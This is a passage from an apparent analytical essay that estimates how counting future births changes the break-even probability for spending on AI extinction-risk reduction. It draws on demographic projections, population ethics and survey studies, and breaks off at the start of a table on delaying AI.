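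Their paper doesn't give a total for the next 200 years, but its other results are enough to estimate one. When fertility is 1.66, delaying a recovery by a year makes the eventual population about 0.7% smaller, which implies that births are falling by about 0.7% a year. Starting from 110 million births in 2100, that rate of decline gives about 9.2 billion more by 2226, for a total of 18.5 billion. If the decline continued forever, there would be about 25 billion births from 2027 onwards. Spears and colleagues get a similar figure, about 26 billion, for births remaining if fertility never recovers, though they count from a few years earlier.

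In one projection with a fertility rate of 1.2, births fall to about 10 million a year by 2280. If births declined steadily to that level, about 16 billion people would be born over the next 200 years.

They also model a recovery in which fertility starts rising towards replacement in 2125 and the population eventually settles at about 8 billion. They assume that people by then live for 100 years, so only 80 million births a year are needed to keep the population stable. The 200-year total is about 20 billion, only 1.5 billion more than if fertility stays at 1.66 forever.

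A recovery raises the 200-year multiplier only from 3.2 to 3.4 because most of its effect comes after 2226. Without a recovery, births will have fallen to about 45 million a year by then, and only 6 or 7 billion more people will ever be born, whereas with one, 80 million people will be born every year for as long as humanity survives. The recovery therefore matters much more to someone who counts all future people than to someone who counts only those born in the next 200 years.

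*Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) extends the UN's statistical method to 2300 and combines it with expert judgment, because economists need population forecasts that far ahead to estimate the damage from carbon emissions. The abstract of a talk on this work, *Very Long-Term Probabilistic Population Projections* (Fields Institute), says the population will probably stabilise in the 22nd century and decline in the 23rd. *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (Nater, 2023) reports a median of 7.5 billion people in 2300 and a likely range of 2 to 26 billion.

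In a stable population, yearly births equal the population divided by life expectancy. If life expectancy is 100 years, the median of 7.5 billion people implies 75 million births a year in 2300, and the range implies 20 million to 260 million. The estimates below assume that births change at a steady rate between 2100 and 2300.

| What happens after 2100 | Births, 2027–2226 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
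| Fertility falls to 1.2 and stays there | 16.0 billion | 2.9 |
| Population falls to 2 billion in 2300 | 17.8 billion | 3.1 |
| Fertility falls to 1.66 and stays there | 18.5 billion | 3.2 |
| Fertility falls to 1.66, then starts recovering in 2125 | 20 billion | 3.4 |
| Population is 7.5 billion in 2300 | 21.6 billion | 3.6 |
| Population rises to 26 billion in 2300 | 27.7 billion | 4.3 |

Raftery and Ševčíková's high population figure for 2300 is 13 times their low one, but the corresponding multipliers are 4.3 and 3.1. The multipliers differ much less because every row includes the same 9.3 billion births by 2100, and populations on different paths take a long time to diverge. Anyone choosing a 200-year horizon can therefore tolerate considerable uncertainty about the population in 2300.

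Errors in the projections for the years before 2100 change the results more than later errors do. Every row of the table uses the UN's medium variant for this century. If births instead follow IHME's fertility rates to 2100 and fertility then stays at 1.59 children per woman, only about 13 billion people are born in 200 years and the multiplier is 2.6, lower than in any row.

### Counting life-years instead of people

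Counting the life-years in whole lives, as Jones does, gives a higher multiplier than counting people. How much higher depends on how many years the present generation has left. Adding up the UN's projected population for each year from 2027 to 2126, assuming a slow decline after 2100, gives about 980 billion life-years. If people born in those years have a life expectancy of 80, they live about 585 billion of them. The present generation lives the remaining 400 billion or so, about 48 years per person.

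INED's table puts current life expectancy at 73.8 years, so a lifespan of 80 years is based on death rates continuing to fall. At 80 years each, the 12 billion people born over the next century would live a total of 960 billion years, and the multiplier is 3.4. If death rates never fell further, newborns would live about 74 years and people alive today would have roughly 45 years left, so the multiplier would still be 3.4.

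The result is more sensitive to mistakes that affect only one side. For example, Lewis's estimate that each living person has 32.5 years left is too low, and using it with his life expectancy figure of 70.5 years would raise the multiplier to 4.1.

The 3.4 also includes years after the horizon. A child born in 2120 contributes a full 80 years, more than 70 of them after 2126. An analyst can instead count only the years people live before the horizon ends.

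| Unit | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years, fertility stays at 1.66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Life-years, whole lives | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| Life-years before the horizon only | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.2 |

(The 200-year figures keep life expectancy at 80. If people born after 2100 lived to 100, the whole-life figure would be about 5.2.)

With a 100-year horizon, counting life-years before the horizon gives almost the same answer as counting people, but only by coincidence. People born during the century live an average of 49 years before it ends, and people alive today have an average of 48 years left, so each person counts about equally. With a 50-year horizon, people not yet born live only about 25 years each before it ends, so they count for less.

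Whether to count whole lives or only the years lived before the horizon depends on the reason for having a horizon. A person who cares about their grandchildren presumably cares about each grandchild's whole life, including the part after 2126. Someone who stops at 2126 because nobody can forecast life after that should not count later years, whoever lives them.

Counting only the years people live before the horizon also softens the cutoff that makes a 100-year horizon look arbitrary. A child born in year 99 adds about one year to the count, and a child born in year 101 adds none. If we counted whole lives, the first child would add 80 years and the second would still add none.

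In the UN's medium variant, as many people as are alive now will be born by early 2092, so Posner's doubling corresponds to a horizon of about 65 years. Jones tripled the stake in life-years, which takes about 10 billion births if each counts as a whole life. The world reaches that number around 2106, after 80 years.

### One country at a time

A government that counts only its own citizens needs a national multiplier, and national multipliers vary far more than global ones. China and Nigeria, for example, have similar numbers of births but very different populations. Sözcü gives the UN's 2026 projections as 8.6 million births in China and 7.7 million in Nigeria. China has about 1.4 billion people and Nigeria about 240 million.

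The Los Angeles Times' *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the UN expects China's population to fall to 633 million by 2100. For that to happen, the number of births has to shrink by roughly a third each generation. China would then have about 470 million births over 100 years, or a third of its present population. If the number of births never changed, the 100-year multiplier would be 1.6.

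Nigeria's births are harder to estimate because fertility is falling while the number of young women is rising. If these effects cancel out and births stay at 7.7 million a year, Nigeria would have 770 million births in a century, more than three times its present population. If births instead fall steadily to half their present level by 2126, the 100-year multiplier would be 3.4.

| Population counted | Births per 1,000 people in 2026 | 50-year multiplier | 100-year multiplier |
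|---|---|---|---|
| China | 6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| World | 16 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Nigeria, constant births | 32 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

A 100-year horizon has little effect on a calculation for China, where the present generation accounts for three quarters of the total stake, but a larger effect for Nigeria, where the present generation accounts for about a quarter.

Shulman and Thornley's calculation covers the United States. INED's table gives a birth rate of 10.4 per 1,000 for Northern America, which is mostly the United States. If annual births stay constant, the multiplier is 1.5 over 50 years and 2.0 over 100.

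Many future Americans will be born in other countries, so the result of an American calculation, unlike a global one, depends on whether it includes future immigrants. Leaving them out underestimates the American population in 2100. Including them raises the multiplier, but it counts some people who are already alive as future people because they haven't moved to the United States yet.

### Projections that ignore AI

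All of these projections extend birth and death trends from a world without advanced AI. But a safety measure protects a future in which humanity has built advanced AI and survived, and people in that future might live much longer or have larger or smaller families.

Longer lives would have little effect on the number of people. When Spears and colleagues raised life expectancy in their population projections from 100 to 120, the results barely changed, because most of the extra years came after the age at which people have children.

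Longer lives could lower the multiplier when it is measured in life-years. Suppose AI leads to medical advances that give everyone, including people alive today, an extra 40 years. The present generation's average remaining life rises from 48 years to 88, and a newborn's from 80 to 120. The present generation gains proportionally more, so the 100-year whole-life multiplier falls from 3.4 to 3.0. If the advances come too late for most people now alive, the multiplier rises instead.

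Changes in fertility have a more direct effect. If births were 10% higher than the UN expects in every year from 2027, the 100-year multiplier would rise from 2.4 to 2.6. It would come close to 4 only if births doubled immediately and stayed doubled for a century.

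## Whether a prevented birth counts as a loss

A 100-year multiplier of 2.4 gives each prevented birth the same weight as a death. Many people would object that someone who is never conceived, unlike someone who dies, loses nothing. If they are right, the 12 billion births projected for the next century add nothing to the loss from an immediate catastrophe, and the multiplier falls to 1.

The longtermist argument assumes that a prevented birth counts as a loss. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, call it the most common argument for making extinction a global priority, and quote Henry Sidgwick, for whom ending humanity would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

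### A catastrophe in 2045

Suppose an AI catastrophe happens at the end of 2045. It kills people who were alive in 2026 and people born since then, and it prevents all later births. The ethical dispute is mostly about the prevented births, because the other people were alive and were killed.

On the UN's main projection, the world will have perhaps 9.4 billion people in 2045. Roughly 2.4 billion of them will have been born since 2026, out of about 2.5 billion births in that period. The other 7 billion are already alive today. Another 1.3 billion people alive today will have died of other causes by then.

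The table applies the baseline measure, which costs $10 trillion and removes 10% of the risk, to this catastrophe.

| Who counts | People | Multiplier | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people already alive in 2026 | 7.0 billion | 0.8 | 1.4% |
| Everyone alive in 2045 | 9.4 billion | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| Everyone alive in 2045 and births prevented up to 2076 | 13.4 billion | 1.6 | 0.75% |
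| Everyone alive in 2045 and births prevented up to 2126 | 18.9 billion | 2.3 | 0.53% |

The first multiplier is below 1 because the formula divides by all 8.3 billion people alive today, and some of them will die before the catastrophe. For the same reason, the last two are slightly below 1.8 and 2.4, their values for an immediate catastrophe.

Someone who gives prevented births no weight at all should therefore use a multiplier of about 1.1. Someone who gives them some weight can put a number on it. Let w be the weight of a prevented birth when a death has a weight of 1. With a 100-year horizon, the multiplier for the 2045 catastrophe is

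m = (9.4 + 9.5w) / 8.3

A weight of 0 gives 1.1, a weight of one half gives 1.7, and a weight of 1 gives 2.3.

A later catastrophe would kill fewer members of the present generation and more of their descendants. The figures below are rough estimates in billions, based on the same projection.

| Date of catastrophe | Deaths among people alive in 2026 | Deaths among people born later | Births prevented up to 2126 |
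|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 8.3 | 0 | 12.0 |
| End of 2045 | 7.0 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| End of 2076 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| End of 2126 | Almost none | 9.8 | 0 |

The number of deaths hardly changes with the date of the catastrophe, so the multiplier for someone who counts only deaths stays between 1 and about 1.2. But by 2076, most of those killed would be people who do not exist today. Someone who cares only about the present generation therefore has half as much reason to prevent a catastrophe in 2076 as one this year, and almost no reason to prevent one in 2126.

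### Making people happy and making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." The second half of this slogan is now known as the intuition of neutrality (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022, *Population ethical intuitions*).

The intuition that a prevented birth is not a loss is strongest for a single family. If a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, they may regret it, but no child has missed out. If they instead have a child knowing that its whole life will be painful, the child has a complaint. Philosophers call this the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life to the world is bad while adding a happy one is neutral.

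Someone who accepts the asymmetry can think an AI catastrophe would be terrible because it would kill 9.4 billion people, yet give no weight to the births it would prevent. The asymmetry is a common reason for thinking that w is 0.

Justifying the asymmetry is harder. Caviola and his co-authors show how neutrality follows from two assumptions. An outcome is better only if it is better for someone, and it can be better for someone only if that person exists in both outcomes being compared. A happy child who would otherwise not exist fails the second condition, so creating the child makes nothing better. By the same reasoning, creating a miserable child would also be neutral, which hardly anybody believes. Defenders of the asymmetry have to add that being born can be worse for a person than never existing but can't be better, which is close to the claim they set out to explain.

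The philosopher Johann Frick tries to explain it by comparing creating a person to making a promise. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. Similarly, if you create a person, you have a reason to make sure their life goes well. Creating someone who is bound to be miserable is like making a promise you know you will break, and creating nobody is like making no promise.

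The forum post *Against conditional beneficence* objects that Frick assumes the asymmetry instead of arguing for it. He allows a person's suffering to be a reason against a world in which that person exists, but he never considers whether their happiness could be a reason in favour of one. The promise analogy shows that reasons can be one-sided, but not that reasons about welfare are. A critic could reply that a happy life is worth having in a way that a kept promise isn't.

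The asymmetry also seems to imply that extinction could be good. Suppose 1% of future people would have lives so bad that it would be better if they had never been born. Preventing those lives would count in favour of extinction, and preventing the happy lives would not count against it. With a 100-year horizon this makes almost no difference, because a 2045 catastrophe would kill 9.4 billion people and prevent only 95 million miserable lives. With no cutoff and 100 trillion future people, it would prevent a trillion miserable lives, which would outweigh the deaths a hundred times over.

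According to an abstract from the Global Priorities Institute, this argument fails because it rests on a misunderstanding of the kind of neutrality involved. Either way, people who accept the asymmetry have a practical reason to prefer a limited horizon, since the problem hardly arises within a century.

### Parfit and Broome on neutrality

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives an example that challenges the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse *for somebody*. A community can choose a safe energy policy or a risky one, in which it buries nuclear waste where an earthquake might one day release it. The risky policy makes people richer for a while, but centuries later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people.

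The risky policy also affected where people worked, whom they married and when they had children. After several centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the safe policy. The victims had lives worth living before the radiation killed them, and they would never have existed otherwise, so the risky policy wasn't worse for them. Parfit thought choosing it was obviously bad anyway. The difficulty of explaining why is known as the non-identity problem.

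In the 2045 example, a $10 trillion safety programme would change many people's jobs, travel and daily routines, and even a small change in when a child is conceived produces a different child. Most of the 2.4 billion young people who would die in 2045 without the programme would therefore never have been born if it had been funded. On a strict reading of the person-affecting view, failing to fund it isn't worse for them, so only the 7 billion people alive today count.

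That is hard to believe, and Parfit suggested a way to avoid it. On his principle, if the same number of people will live in either case, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. About as many children will be born before 2045 with the programme as without it, so the principle puts the 2.4 billion back into the count. It still leaves out prevented births, because extinction changes how many people live as well as who they are. The non-identity problem is a good objection to the strict person-affecting view, but someone can accept that objection and still be neutral about adding people.

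John Broome, an economist and philosopher, argues against neutrality itself. Suppose a couple can have no child, a child who lives happily for 40 years, or a child who lives just as happily for 80. If neutrality means that adding a happy child is *exactly as good* as adding nobody, then both lives are as good as no child and must be equally good, but the longer life is clearly better for the child.

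Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, avoids the contradiction by restricting neutrality. In its basic form, the restriction makes adding people neutral only if no other outcome would be even better for those same people. Having the child with the 40-year life then isn't neutral, because the couple could have given the same child 80 years. Having the child with the 80-year life can still be neutral. The restriction makes no difference to people who never exist, so w stays at 0 and the multiplier at 1.1.

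Another way out is to say that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either, in the way that a career in music might be neither better nor worse than one in law. Broome's reply is that neutrality of this kind is "greedy", because it can cancel out definite harms. Suppose a family has one child who will live for 80 years. Compare three outcomes:

| Outcome | First child lives | Second child lives |
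|---|---|---|
| A | 80 years | Never born |
| B | 80 years | 20 years |
| C | 60 years | 60 years |

Adding the second child is neutral, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because it has more years of happy life and shares them equally. C is therefore not worse than A either, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. But the child who exists in both A and C loses 20 years in C and gets nothing in return, so the supposedly neutral addition of a second child has offset that loss.

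This matters for extinction because surviving 2045 would both save 9.4 billion lives and add billions of people. If the additions are greedy, they can cancel the benefit of saving lives, and survival may no longer count as better than extinction. The multiplier would then have no definite value, instead of being 1.1, and the break-even calculation couldn't be done.

Broome concludes that neutrality is false. He thinks there is a neutral level of lifetime wellbeing, and that a new life makes the world better if it is above that level and worse if it is below. The weight of a prevented birth then depends on how far an average life is above the neutral level. If subtracting that level leaves an average life with three quarters of its full value, w is 0.75 and the multiplier is 2.0. Broome's argument doesn't establish where the neutral level is, and if most people's lives were below it, prevented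 births would count in favour of extinction.

A person gets the full 2.3 only if they think every happy life makes the world better by the whole amount of happiness in it. Caviola and colleagues call this totalism. The best-known objection is Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which is that totalism implies a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone is perfectly happy.

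The objection has less force for a break-even calculation with a short horizon. A few billion births over a century would roughly maintain the current population, and nobody is proposing to trade present happiness for an enormous population of miserable people. Someone who rejects totalism as a general theory can still use it for this calculation.

Some people respond to the Repugnant Conclusion by holding that each additional life adds less value than the one before. This would also put w between 0 and 1. Beckstead (2013) argues against both this view and person-affecting views, and treats them as two of the strongest objections to the claim that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important. More than 100 billion people have already lived, so if value diminishes with each life and past people count towards the total, the next 9.5 billion might add very little.

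### Reasons that don't depend on the number of births

Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. Extinction seems to be different because nobody would live on after them. Totalism explains this difference by the happy lives that would have followed, but several philosophers have explained it without assuming that we should create as many happy people as possible.

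Frick thinks that humanity itself is valuable and that we should preserve valuable things. Someone can want tigers to survive without wanting as many tigers as possible, and can feel the same way about humans. This lets Frick be neutral about creating happy people and still think that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

On Frick's view, the formula adds one fixed loss for the end of humanity instead of a loss for each prevented birth. If that loss is as bad as 5 billion deaths, the multiplier for a 2045 catastrophe is 1.7, and if it is as bad as 50 billion, the multiplier is 7.2. We can't tell from Frick's argument which is closer. On this view, the choice between a 50-year and a 100-year horizon doesn't matter. Birth rates don't matter either, since humanity would still exist in 2200 if it had only 2 billion people.

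Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that causing our own extinction would wrong people who are already dead. Our ancestors sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and ending humanity would make those sacrifices less worthwhile. This too would add a fixed amount, though probably not a very large one, because most of those sacrifices have already done a lot of good. For example, someone who died building a sewer in 1860 has protected several generations from cholera, and extinction in 2045 wouldn't undo that.

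Samuel Scheffler's *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) argues that people alive now need others to live after them. He asks the reader to imagine living a full life but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after their death. In another scenario, everyone becomes infertile and the last people die of old age. Neither scenario shortens the reader's life, but Scheffler thinks many people would stop seeing the point of what they do. There would be little reason to spend a career looking for a cancer treatment that might take 50 years to develop, and people might lose interest even in things with no obvious link to the future.

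How much Scheffler's argument raises the multiplier depends on how extinction happens. Suppose everyone becomes infertile in 2045, and each of the 9.4 billion people alive loses a tenth of the value of their remaining life. Together they lose the equivalent of 940 million deaths, even though nobody has died and prevented births aren't counted. If an AI system instead kills everyone within a few days, there is hardly any time for life to lose its point. The deaths are already counted, so his argument adds little, and the multiplier is only slightly above 1.1.

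People might also lose some of that value before 2045 if they came to expect extinction. A safety measure that reassured them would then be worth something even if the catastrophe was never going to happen.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns asks what would make it wrong to cause or allow human extinction. She considers four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of people from being born, it would destroy rational life and civilisation, it would cause existing people pain or death, and it would traumatise people psychologically. As a contractualist, she thinks an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. People who will never exist can't reject a principle, and neither can civilisation, so only the last two reasons, pain or death and psychological trauma, count.

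This also implies a multiplier of about 1.1, with a little added for distress. But contractualists usually compare the complaints of individuals and are suspicious of adding them up, so Finneron-Burns's reasoning doesn't fit easily into a calculation that multiplies lives by dollars. Beard and Kaczmarek also deny that contractualism must exclude the unborn, because they think nothing in the theory prevents a possible person from having a claim to exist.

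The table compares the views for a 2045 catastrophe that kills everyone quickly, with a 100-year horizon.

| View | Why prevented births matter | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Narveson and Roberts | They don't | 1.1 |
| Finneron-Burns | They don't, except through the distress of people alive at the time | About 1.1 |
| Scheffler | Living people need successors | Slightly above 1.1 |
| Frick | Humanity would end | 1.1 plus an unspecified amount |
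| Broome | Each life above the neutral level makes the world better | Usually between 1.1 and 2.3 |
| Totalism | Each happy life makes the world better by its full value | 2.3 |

### What people say about extinction

Most of these arguments appeal to intuitions that the reader is supposed to share, so it is useful to know how many people do. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers say that people who chose the second difference find extinction "uniquely bad".

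The study randomly assigned 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States to different versions of the question. In one version, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. Another replaced the people with zebras. A third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences, and a fourth said that the survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long and happy future.

| Version | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
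|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation version is the most relevant here because nobody dies in it. The harms are prevented births, the end of humanity and the disappointment of people who can't have children. In Britain, twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad in this version as in the one with deaths, which suggests that thinking about so many victims had distracted people from the other harms. The effect in the United States was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

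Among 196 Oxford students, 37% gave this answer to the basic question. The researchers also tested 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, and 86% of those who saw the basic question gave the same answer. This is unsurprising, but it means that people who write break-even calculations about extinction may have unusual views about what they are measuring.

The 23% may leave out some people who count prevented births, because someone who gives full weight to births over only the next 100 years should choose the first difference, as should someone who gives them no weight. If 80% of the world's 8.3 billion people die and the survivors have children at the projected rate, the catastrophe causes 6.6 billion deaths and prevents 9.6 billion births over the century. Killing the remaining 20% adds only 1.7 billion deaths and 2.4 billion prevented births. The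 second difference is greater only for someone who looks far enough ahead for humanity to recover, or who agrees with Frick that humanity's survival matters in itself.

In one study by Caviola and colleagues, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They then rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person, from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). Adding an extremely happy person got an average rating of 5.1, and adding an extremely unhappy one got 3.1. These ratings are almost the same distance from 4, so the participants, on average, accepted neither neutrality nor the asymmetry.

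A second study, with 369 Americans, varied the starting population.

| Person added | To an empty world | To a world of 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely happy | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Extremely unhappy | 2.4 | 3.1 |

People cared less about one more life when there were already 10 billion, which gives some support to the view that each additional life adds less value as the population grows. In another study, 789 people chose between civilisations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. Those who read about happy civilisations preferred 10,000 people to 1,000 but preferred 1 billion to 10 billion, even though the researchers had told them there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources.

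An earlier survey by the economist Dean Spears, which Caviola and colleagues describe, also found little support for the asymmetry. Spears asked participants about a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% thought that the child's happiness and suffering were both relevant to the decision, and 15% thought that only suffering was.

These results are evidence that w is above zero for most people, but they are only weak evidence of its size. Nobody asked participants how many happy people the world would have to gain to make up for one death. The new people in Caviola's studies were also as happy as possible, and most people born in the next century won't be that happy. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if "a happy person" comes into existence, without saying how happy, the average answer was 4.5 out of 7, much closer to neutral.

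The answers may also depend on which other options people are given. The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of research, asked two experts to review the Caviola studies. One of them, Stijn Bruers, had only weak confidence that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, because he expects their views to change with the set of populations they can choose from. Roberts would probably agree with Bruers that the options matter, since her version of neutrality depends on which other outcomes are possible. Reinstein, summing up the evaluations, calls the work a strong start that needs follow-up.

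People can agree that extinction would be worse than they had thought without changing their priorities. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, divided 1,000 Americans into two groups and asked both how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be society's very highest priority. In one group, the median answer was 20%. The other group first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, which made the scale of extinction more obvious. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

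The comparison with a city halved the required probability, as a multiplier of 2 would. But when both groups said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education, their answers were almost identical. Either people don't set priorities by comparing probabilities with thresholds, or they don't take their stated thresholds very seriously.

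### Using a weighted multiplier

Someone who has read these arguments may still be unsure how much a prevented birth should count. They can still make a decision by treating the moral question like any other uncertain input and averaging the values that different views assign, weighted by how likely each view seems to be true.

For example, suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that prevented births don't matter, a 20% chance that each matters half as much as a death, and a 30% chance that each matters as much as a death. A prevented birth then gets an average weight of 0.4. For a catastrophe in 2045 and a 100-year horizon, the multiplier is (9.4 + 0.4 × 9.5) / 8.3, or about 1.6, and the break-even probability for the baseline measure is 0.76%.

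The analyst has to average across the three views before calculating the break-even probability. The views separately give thresholds of 1.06%, 0.71% and 0.53%, and the weighted average of these, 0.83%, is too high. If the real probability of catastrophe were 0.8%, this person would reject the measure even though, by their own estimate, it would provide about $10.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $10 trillion.

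The main problem with this method is that a view with enormous stakes can dominate the average even if the person thinks it very unlikely to be right. The person in the example considered different weights for a prevented birth but assumed that the 100-year horizon is correct. Suppose they allow a 1% chance that everyone who will ever live counts fully, with no cutoff. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people, the multiplier for that view is about 12,000. The weighted multiplier then rises from 1.6 to about 120 (1% of 12,000), and the break-even probability falls to roughly 0.01%.

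They could rule out views without a cutoff, but it would be strange to be uncertain whether prevented births matter at all and completely certain that those after 2126 don't. They could also give each view a fixed share of influence, however large the stakes are on that view. This would stop the 1% view from dominating the result, but they would have to give up the assumption that a death is an equally large loss on every view. The weighted multiplier of 1.6 also depends on that assumption.

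## How far the multiplier lowers the justifying probability

The threshold for a given horizon is the baseline threshold of 1.2% divided by that horizon's multiplier. On the UN's main projection, the multiplier is 1.8 for a 50-year horizon and about 2.5 for a 100-year one. A multiplier of 4 is near the top of the range for 200 years.

| Horizon | Multiplier | Break-even probability | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
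| Present generation only | 1 | 1.2% | 1 in 83 |
| 50 years | 1.8 | 0.67% | 1 in 149 |
| 100 years | 2.5 | 0.48% | 1 in 208 |
| 200 years, high estimate | 4 | 0.30% | 1 in 332 |

The first 50 years of births lower the threshold the most, by 0.54 percentage points. The next 50 years lower it by 0.19 and the century after that by 0.18. Demographers can also forecast the first 50 years best, so an analyst who distrusts every projection beyond 2076 still gets more than half of the reduction. The whole reduction depends on giving a prevented birth the same weight as a death, and for someone who counts only deaths, the threshold stays close to 1.2%.

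### Errors in the cost and the effectiveness

The cost C and the effectiveness e are guesses, and either could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Cost | Share of risk removed | Present generation only | Multiplier of 1.8 | Multiplier of 2.5 | Multiplier of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 10% | 0.12% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| $10 trillion | 10% | 1.2% | 0.67% | 0.48% | 0.30% |
| $10 trillion | 1% | 12% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
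| $100 trillion | 10% | 12% | 6.7% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| $100 trillion | 1% | Never justified | 67% | 48% | 30% |

A tenfold error in either input changes the threshold more than going from no horizon to a 200-year one. If the measure costs ten times as much as assumed and removes only a tenth as much of the risk, the threshold rises by a factor of 100. In the last row, no probability is high enough to justify the measure if only the present generation counts. On the baseline inputs, certain extinction would cost $8,300 trillion, and 1% of that is $83 trillion, which is less than the measure costs.

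Cost and effectiveness may rise together, though. A $100 trillion programme would probably remove more of the danger than a $10 trillion one. If it removed half the danger, its threshold would be 2.4%, only twice the baseline. The threshold depends on the ratio of C to e, so the relevant uncertainty is in that ratio. If an analyst's highest estimate of the ratio is more than four times the lowest, studying the measure will probably do more to settle the decision than arguing about the horizon.

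The horizon still matters when the measure's effect is uncertain. Suppose an analyst thinks a $10 trillion measure is equally likely to remove 1% or 10% of the risk. The average is 5.5%, which gives a threshold of 2.2% if only the present generation counts. A multiplier of 2.5 lowers this to 0.88%, the same proportional reduction as in the baseline. Counting more people whose lives are good can only lower the threshold, while better evidence about the measure could raise or lower it.

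### Gambles in which later generations also win

The baseline cost is a fixed sum of money, so counting more people increases the benefit and leaves the cost unchanged. The decision whether to build powerful AI at all is different, because refusing to build it removes the danger but also gives up whatever the AI would have done for people alive today and everyone born later.

Suppose a life is worth 1 without the AI and 1 + b with it, and the AI has a probability d of causing extinction. With mN people in the count, the gamble is worth taking if

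(1 − d) × mN × (1 + b) > mN

The number of people appears on both sides of the inequality and cancels, leaving d < b / (1 + b). If the AI would make every life 10% better, the highest acceptable risk is 9.1%, whether the analyst counts only the living or everyone born in the next 200 years.

If the AI would benefit only people alive today, the multiplier doesn't cancel. Later generations could then lose everything but gain nothing, so the condition becomes d < b / (m + b). The highest acceptable risk is still 9.1% when only the present generation counts, but it falls to 3.8% with a multiplier of 2.5 and 2.4% with a multiplier of 4.

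Jones finds the same cancellation in an economic model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which preceded his work on safety spending. Each year that society uses advanced AI, consumption grows by 10%, and there is a small chance that everyone dies. Jones values a year of an average American's life at $250,000, about six times annual consumption. At a 1% annual risk, the expected loss from a year of AI is therefore worth 6% of a year's consumption, less than the 10% gain, so society should use it. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should stop at once. Neither the size of the population nor the discount rate affects the decision, because everyone gets the higher growth and bears the risk.

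The same condition determines when to stop. As people get richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, and eventually the risk is no longer worth it. How soon that happens depends on γ, the parameter economists use to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI use at 1% annual risk | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
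| 1 (extra consumption loses value slowly) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 (loses value fast) | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says that the annual risks of 1% and 2% are "completely made up". The table is still useful for comparing how much the disputed assumptions matter, because changing γ from 1 to 2 cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of eight, while changing the horizon has no effect on it.

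The cancellation requires later generations to gain as much from AI as the living do. In Jones's second model they gain less, because the economy would grow by 2% a year even without AI and make distant generations rich anyway. They still have just as much to lose from extinction, the risk of which comes all at once in this model. If AI brought unlimited consumption immediately, society should accept a risk of up to 7.1% when γ is 2. The limit falls to 3.1% when Jones gives the future more weight by lowering the discount rate.

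If AI also halved the death rate, giving the future more weight would raise the limit from 30% to 91% instead of lowering it, because future people would gain longer lives, which ordinary growth doesn't bring them. The 91% is partly due to faster population growth, since the model keeps the birth rate the same while deaths fall. Jones therefore adds a simpler case in which a fixed number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. Someone who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting would then accept a risk of up to 50%, and the number of people again cancels out of the calculation.

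### Delays

Most proposals for slowing AI would postpone its benefits instead of giving them up. The people who lose most from a delay are those who die before it ends. Someone born in 2060 loses little if a medical breakthrough comes in 2036 instead of 2035, but loses their whole life if humanity goes extinct in 2035. The multiplier therefore applies to the benefit of a delay and hardly at all to its harm.

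Suppose, as an extreme case, that advanced AI would end all deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, so a one-year delay would mean 62 million deaths, or 0.75% of the present generation. The delay would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. With a multiplier of 2.5, a cut of 0.30 points would be enough.

| What AI would do | Cut needed, present generation only | Multiplier of 1.8 | Multiplier of 2.5 | Multiplier of 4 |
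|---|---|---|---|---|
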